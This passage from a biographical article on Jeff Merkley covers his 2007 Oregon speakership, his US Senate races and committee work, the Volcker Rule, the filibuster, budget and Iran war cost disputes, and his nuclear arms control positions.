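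The same summaries credit him with an 18% increase for state universities, worth $1.4 billion. If that were the increase, the universities would already have been getting almost $8 billion, far more than the schools, so $1.4 billion may have been their total budget. The press release says that higher education received $87 million above the "essential budget level", the state's estimate of the cost of continuing existing services, and that funding for student grants rose 80%.

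Republicans supported the school budget but objected to raising taxes when the state already expected an extra $2.5 billion in revenue. In *Final Legislative Report* (2007), Richardson wrote that Democrats had never justified the increases they wanted.

The main fight was over a proposed cigarette tax of 84 cents a pack to insure more than 100,000 children. Merkley argued that smoking cost the public about $11 a pack, so smokers could reasonably contribute. The House voted 35 to 22 for the bill, one vote short of the three-fifths majority that Oregon requires for tax increases. The legislature then put the plan on the ballot, and voters rejected it that November.

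Merkley also met resistance over a law that pooled health insurance for school employees across the state. He argued that a single pool would cut overhead and leave more money for classrooms. Some districts, including David Douglas, where he had gone to high school, wanted to keep their own plans.

### Gay rights

Legislators had introduced bills against anti-gay discrimination in every regular session since 1973, according to the Williams Institute's *Oregon* (2009). The Senate passed one in 2005, but it died in the House, where Minnis refused to allow a vote on gay rights. Since the Senate was already willing, the change of control in the House probably made the 2007 laws possible.

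Kulongoski had set up a task force in February 2006, and that December it recommended both a ban on discrimination and legal recognition for same-sex couples.

Senate Bill 2 banned discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity in employment, housing, public services, education and businesses open to the public, and it let victims sue for damages. Jeff Kruse, a Republican senator, said the bill was badly written and would violate the constitution. According to Stembridge's *Staff Measure Summary* (2007), religious freedom was a major issue in the House committee, which responded by widening the exemptions for religious organizations. These organizations could, for example, consider sexual orientation when hiring for work closely connected to their main purpose. The committee's vote was 5–1.

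House Bill 2007 let same-sex couples register as domestic partners and receive nearly 500 of the rights that state law gave married couples. Stembridge's *Staff Measure Summary* (2007) notes that the bill could not give them federal rights or make other states recognize the partnership.

The two sides disagreed about Measure 36, a 2004 ballot measure that limited marriage in Oregon to one man and one woman. Opponents of partnerships with the benefits of marriage saw them as a way around that vote. Kate Brown, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had already answered this in 2005. In The Spokesman-Review's *Oregon House speaker refuses gay rights vote*, she said that nothing in the measure prohibited civil unions and cited a poll in which 49% of voters supported them and 30% opposed them.

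Some House Republicans proposed a smaller set of benefits for any two people who lived together and depended on each other, such as elderly sisters. Kim Thatcher preferred this proposal, according to a news report copied by markyoung13 (2007) in *oregon house to vote on gay rights bill*. The Democrats kept the full set of rights but changed the term "civil union" to "domestic partnership". Some supporters hoped the new term would help if opponents forced a public vote.

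All 31 Democrats and three Republicans voted for the bill on April 17. During the debate, House pages tried to keep the partner of Democratic representative and future governor Tina Kotek off the floor because she was not a family member, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon House Votes for Domestic Partnership*.

### Smoking, bottles, loans and land

The new smoking law extended Oregon's indoor ban to bars, taverns and bingo halls, mainly to protect their workers. Another law added water bottles to the Bottle Bill, which gives customers back a small deposit when they return their drink containers. This was the first change to the Bottle Bill since Oregon adopted it in 1971. Both measures started in the Senate.

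The interest cap was one of Merkley's own priorities. Short-term lenders were charging triple-digit annual rates, which he said drove families into bankruptcy. The lenders replied that a 36% cap would put them out of business and leave people with poor credit fewer places to borrow.

The parties cooperated least on land use. Measure 37, another 2004 ballot measure, had entitled landowners to compensation or an exemption when land-use rules reduced their property's value. Five legislators from both parties spent months trying to agree on changes, but the talks failed amid Republican opposition. Democrats then wrote their own version and sent it to the voters.

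Richardson complained that the Democrats had shut Republicans out of the final bill. The Democrats had also written the ballot title and explanation, bypassing the usual process, in which state officials propose the wording and courts can review it. His objection was fair because the Democrats had promised to include Republicans, although Republicans had helped cause the joint effort to fail. Voters approved the changes in November 2007.

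Merkley had announced his campaign for the US Senate on August 1, five weeks after the session ended. He remained Speaker while he ran, and resigned from the Oregon House on January 2, 2009, the day before he became a senator.

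## The US Senate since 2009: elections, committees and main work

Merkley narrowly won the 2008 Democratic primary, beating Steve Novick, a Portland lawyer and activist, by about 45% to 42%. Novick criticized him for voting in the Oregon House in March 2003 for a resolution that backed American troops in Iraq and also praised George W. Bush. Merkley replied that he had spoken against the war in the debate and had voted yes for the sake of the troops.

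The general election against Gordon Smith was about as close. Merkley led slightly in polls in July, was well behind in August and was nearly tied with Smith by the end. He won 49% to 46%, and Smith conceded two days after the election. Merkley carried only eight of Oregon's 36 counties, but he won Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, by 142,000 votes, more than twice his statewide margin of about 59,000. A candidate from the small, conservative Constitution Party took about 5%. Smith would have needed more than four in five of those votes to catch up, so that candidate probably didn't decide the race. Barack Obama's 16-point win in Oregon on the same day must have helped Merkley.

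His later races were much easier:

| Year | Republican opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Monica Wehby | 56% to 37% |
| 2020 | Jo Rae Perkins | 57% to 39% |
| 2026 | David Brock Smith | about 59% for Merkley in early returns |

The 2026 figure comes from OPB's *US Sen. Jeff Merkley leads in early returns* (2026) and reflects the count at 8 p.m. on election night, so the final share may differ a little.

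Merkley considered retiring in 2025. He told OPB (*U.S. Sen. Jeff Merkley was headed for retirement*, 2026) that Donald Trump's actions, including appointing loyalists and using the National Guard, changed his mind. He had been calling Trump the biggest threat to the Constitution since the Civil War, and he felt he could not say that and then retire.

Brock Smith, a state senator from Port Orford, campaigned mainly against the Democrats who run Oregon. He argued that residents paid high taxes and faced soaring living costs without seeing a return on their money, and that one-party rule had put the state last "in almost all metrics". This argument applied more to the governor and legislature than to a US senator. It probably reached few voters, since Smith had raised only about $120,000 by June 30, compared with Merkley's $4.5 million.

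### Committee seats

Most of a senator's detailed work happens in committees, which hold hearings, question officials and rewrite bills before the full Senate sees them. The chair sets the committee's agenda. The ranking member leads the minority party's members and has a staff.

| Committee | Merkley's dates | Leading posts | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | 2009–2017 | Chair of the economic policy subcommittee, 2013–2015 | Banks, mortgages, Federal Reserve nominees |
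| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | 2009–2013 | none | Health care, schools, workplace law |
| Environment and Public Works | since 2009 | Chair of the chemical safety subcommittee, 2021–2025 | Pollution, highways, water projects |
| Budget | since 2009 | Ranking member since January 2025 | The overall plan for spending and taxes |
| Appropriations | since 2013 | Ranking member for agriculture, 2015–2021; chair for the interior and environment, 2021–2025, and ranking member since | Yearly funding for federal agencies |
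| Foreign Relations | since 2017 | Ranking member of the subcommittee on multilateral development and institutions, from 2017 | Treaties, ambassadors, arms sales |
| Rules and Administration | since 2021 | none | Federal elections, the Senate's own rules |

Merkley was on the health committee when Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. He added an amendment that requires employers to give new mothers break time and a private space to pump breast milk. On the environment committee, he helped negotiate the 2016 overhaul of the main law on toxic chemicals, which had made it very hard for the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict a chemical already on the market. The agency must now review such chemicals and judge their safety without weighing the cost of regulation.

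Members of the Appropriations Committee have the most direct influence over federal spending. Merkley's subcommittee on the interior and environment funds national parks, the Forest Service and the Indian Health Service, which all matter in Oregon, where the federal government owns about half the land. He also sits on the energy and water subcommittee, which funds the nuclear warheads the Energy Department builds. During the 2026 campaign, he pointed to drought relief for farmers and a Coast Guard rescue helicopter he had helped keep in Newport.

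### The Volcker Rule

Merkley joined the Banking Committee during the financial crisis. He was the first Democratic senator to announce that he would oppose a second term for Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, because he thought Bernanke had failed to see the recession coming. He also championed a ban on "liar loans", mortgages that lenders granted without checking whether borrowers could repay them.

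His best-known work there is the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had proposed it. The government insures bank deposits and lends to banks in trouble, so a bank that makes risky trades can keep the profits and leave the public with part of the losses. Volcker wanted banks with that protection to stick to serving customers.

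Merkley and Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, turned the idea into an amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill in May 2010. It never got its own vote in the Senate. Republicans objected to bringing it up, so the two senators attached it to a Republican amendment about car dealers, and the sponsor then withdrew that amendment. Negotiators from the House and Senate put a weaker version into the final law. It has two main parts:

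- **Trading:** a bank, or any company in the same group, cannot buy and sell securities or derivatives for short-term profit on its own account.
- **Funds:** a bank cannot own hedge funds or private equity funds, except for small stakes worth up to 3% of its core capital in total.

Banks can still trade government bonds, hedge their own risks and make markets, which means holding a stock of securities so that customers can buy or sell at any time. Market making is the hard part to police. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of bonds from a pension fund and sells them three weeks later at a profit. The trades look the same whether the bank was serving the pension fund or betting that the price would rise.

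Five agencies took until December 2013 to write the detailed rule. They presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was a forbidden bet unless the bank showed otherwise. Banks complained that this was costly and would make them reluctant to hold bonds for customers. Some evidence supports the second complaint. The economists Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou found that after the rule took effect, the banks it covered did less market making in corporate bonds under stress, and other dealers didn't fully make up the difference.

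In 2018, Congress passed a law, which Merkley voted against, exempting most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule. In 2019, regulators stopped presuming that positions held for less than 60 days were proprietary trades, and gave banks more freedom to rely on their own risk limits. In 2020, they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including venture capital. The basic ban on proprietary trading remains, but regulators now rely more on banks' own explanations of why they trade.

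### The filibuster

Ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents do not have to speak, or even turn up, because an absence has the same effect as a "no" vote. In late 2010 Merkley began circulating a proposal to change this. In January 2011 he joined Tom Udall of New Mexico and Tom Harkin of Iowa in proposing a wider package. It would also have ended filibusters on whether to take up a bill and guaranteed the minority the chance to offer some amendments.

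Merkley himself proposed the "talking filibuster". If a majority voted to end debate but fell short of 60 votes, opponents would have to keep speaking on the floor. Once none of them wanted to continue, a simple majority could end debate. He thought this would preserve the filibuster for issues the minority cared deeply about, and let voters see who was blocking a bill and why.

The Senate rejected his proposal, with 46 votes for and 49 against. It would have needed two-thirds under the existing rules, although reformers argued that a simple majority could adopt new rules at the start of a Congress.

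Opponents of weakening the filibuster argue that it forces the majority to seek support from the other party, so that major laws last when control changes. They also argue that the majority leader can prevent senators from offering amendments, which leaves the minority little to bargain with except the filibuster. Merkley's guarantee of amendments was meant to answer this second objection, which he had reason to take seriously after his years in the minority in Oregon.

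A more practical problem is that forty-one senators taking turns could hold the floor for weeks. The Senate could do little else in that time, so the majority might suffer more than the speakers. Both parties also value the filibuster more when they are out of power. Senate Democrats have used it against Trump's agenda since January 2025, and when Trump urged Republicans to abolish it that autumn, their leaders refused.

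The Senate has weakened the filibuster for nominations but not for ordinary bills. Democrats ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominees in 2013, with Merkley's support, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. On April 4 of that year, Merkley began speaking against Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the court and continued for 15 hours and 28 minutes. The speech could not delay the vote, which Republican leaders had already scheduled.

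In 2021 the filibuster stopped the For the People Act, of which Merkley was the lead Senate sponsor. The bill would have set national standards for voting, required more disclosure of political donors and restricted gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. All 50 Republicans voted against taking it up. The Senate came closest to adopting Merkley's idea of a talking filibuster in January 2022, when Democrats tried to create one for a later voting bill, but two of them, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, joined the Republicans to defeat the change.

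He gave a still longer speech on October 21 and 22, 2025, a protest of 22 hours and 36 minutes against what he called Trump's authoritarianism. It was the fourth-longest in Senate history, ten minutes longer than the one Wayne Morse, another Oregon senator, gave in 1953. Merkley was not trying to block a particular bill.

### The federal budget and the cost of the Iran war

The Budget Committee writes a yearly resolution that sets totals for spending and revenue. The resolution can also allow reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill with a simple majority. Republicans used it in 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and cut spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

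As ranking member, Merkley fought over how to count the bill's cost. The tax cuts were due to expire, so the usual method counted extending them as lost revenue. Using that method, the CBO estimated that the bill would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The committee's chair, Lindsey Graham, counted the extension as costing nothing because it would leave people's taxes unchanged.

Graham's method describes what taxpayers would notice. But Congress had made many of the tax cuts temporary in 2017 partly to hold down their official cost, and under his method Congress would never count the cost of the later years. Merkley had the better argument, but the Senate sided with Graham, 53 to 47.

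Merkley, Elizabeth Warren and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the CBO asking for a full estimate of the cost of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The Pentagon had given Congress a figure of $25 billion in April, then raised it to $29 billion. Outside estimates that included damaged bases were $40 billion to $50 billion, according to *Merkley, Wyden, Lawmakers Urge Nonpartisan Congressional Scorekeeper to Determine True Cost*, from Merkley's office.

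They were not the first to ask. Their letter was dated May 27, while Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, had written to the CBO in early March, as News From The States reported. The study appeared on September 15, and Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026) credits Boyle with requesting it. Its main findings were:

- The war had cost the Pentagon $38 billion through July, mostly to replace munitions, and would cost another $2 billion to $3 billion a month if the fighting continued.
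- The United States had probably used between half and two-thirds of its missile defense interceptors since June 2025, and rebuilding the stock would take at least five years.
- Higher energy costs accounted for more than 40% of consumer inflation in the second quarter of 2026.
- Nearly 37% of the $67.1 billion that the White House had requested in a war funding bill had no direct connection to the war.

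The total was almost the same as the $37.5 billion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given in July. That does not settle whether the administration had been understating the cost, as the senators suspected. The Pentagon did not answer the CBO's requests for information, so the office relied largely on public reports. It left out repairs to American bases, which had accounted for much of the original gap, and veterans' future health care.

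Merkley then tried to end the war by cutting off its funding. On December 1, ten days before a government funding deadline, he, Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine announced an amendment to do so, according to *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), from Merkley's office. Senators often attach such demands to funding bills because those bills have to pass in some form, but the government can shut down if neither side gives way.

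### Foreign policy and arms control

Merkley led the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a panel of legislators and officials that monitors human rights there, from 2021 to 2023. With Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, he sponsored the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021. Under the law, US customs officials presume that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labor and block them unless the importer can prove otherwise. Shifting the burden of proof made the law much stronger, because outside inspectors can rarely check conditions in Xinjiang.

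Merkley works on nuclear weapons policy mostly with Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. They co-chair the Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group with two House Democrats, John Garamendi and Don Beyer.

In March 2026 they pressed the administration to deny Saudi Arabia the means to produce weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, according to *Call Out Hypocrisy of Trump Administration* (2026), from Senator Edward Markey's office. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country with a civilian program could move toward a weapon fairly quickly. The usual argument for a looser deal is that the Saudis could buy reactors from China or Russia instead, with fewer conditions.

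In October, Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution that would force a Senate vote on blocking the proposed nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). A president can veto such a resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop an agreement the president wants.

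In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, the working group's leaders also demanded more information about the interceptors for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) cited a CBO estimate that the system could cost $1.2 trillion.

On November 24, 2026, Merkley and Markey asked Hegseth to drop plans for new tactical nuclear weapons. These are usually less powerful than the weapons of the strategic triad and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026) recounts that the United States retired most of its stock in the 1990s under George H. W. Bush. The senators argued that leaders might consider smaller weapons more "usable", which would make nuclear war more likely. They called tactical nuclear weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction", according to *New Pentagon Strategy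 Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026).

Supporters of such weapons point out that Russia has far more of them. They argue that a president with only much larger weapons might not respond to a small attack. Merkley's 1986 study of the Trident II set out a similar case for limited nuclear responses, without taking a side. But the United States already keeps nuclear bombs with adjustable power in Europe, and since about 2019 the Navy has carried a small warhead on some of its Trident II missiles. The case for more therefore depends on showing that these are too few, too slow or too easy to stop. It also depends on both sides keeping a nuclear war small once it has started, which nobody has ever had to try.

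Merkley's record on artificial intelligence is short. In April 2023 he cosponsored Senator Ed Markey's Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill never came to a vote and expired with that Congress in January 2025. In September 2026 he called for a federal AI regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. According to *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety* (Merison, 2026), he said experts had recommended this at a recent briefing.

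### The next Congress

Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027. Merkley is next in line to chair the Budget Committee, but the party had not settled its committee posts when OPB reported on them the day after the election. He has said he would like Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to become majority leader.

Merkley says that as chair he would try to reduce the national debt by cutting wasteful defense spending and reversing tax breaks that he believes favor billionaires. The post would help him with only part of this. A budget resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president, but Trump could veto a bill that changes taxes. Cuts to particular weapons would have to go through the appropriations and armed services committees, where many members have bases or defense factories in their states.
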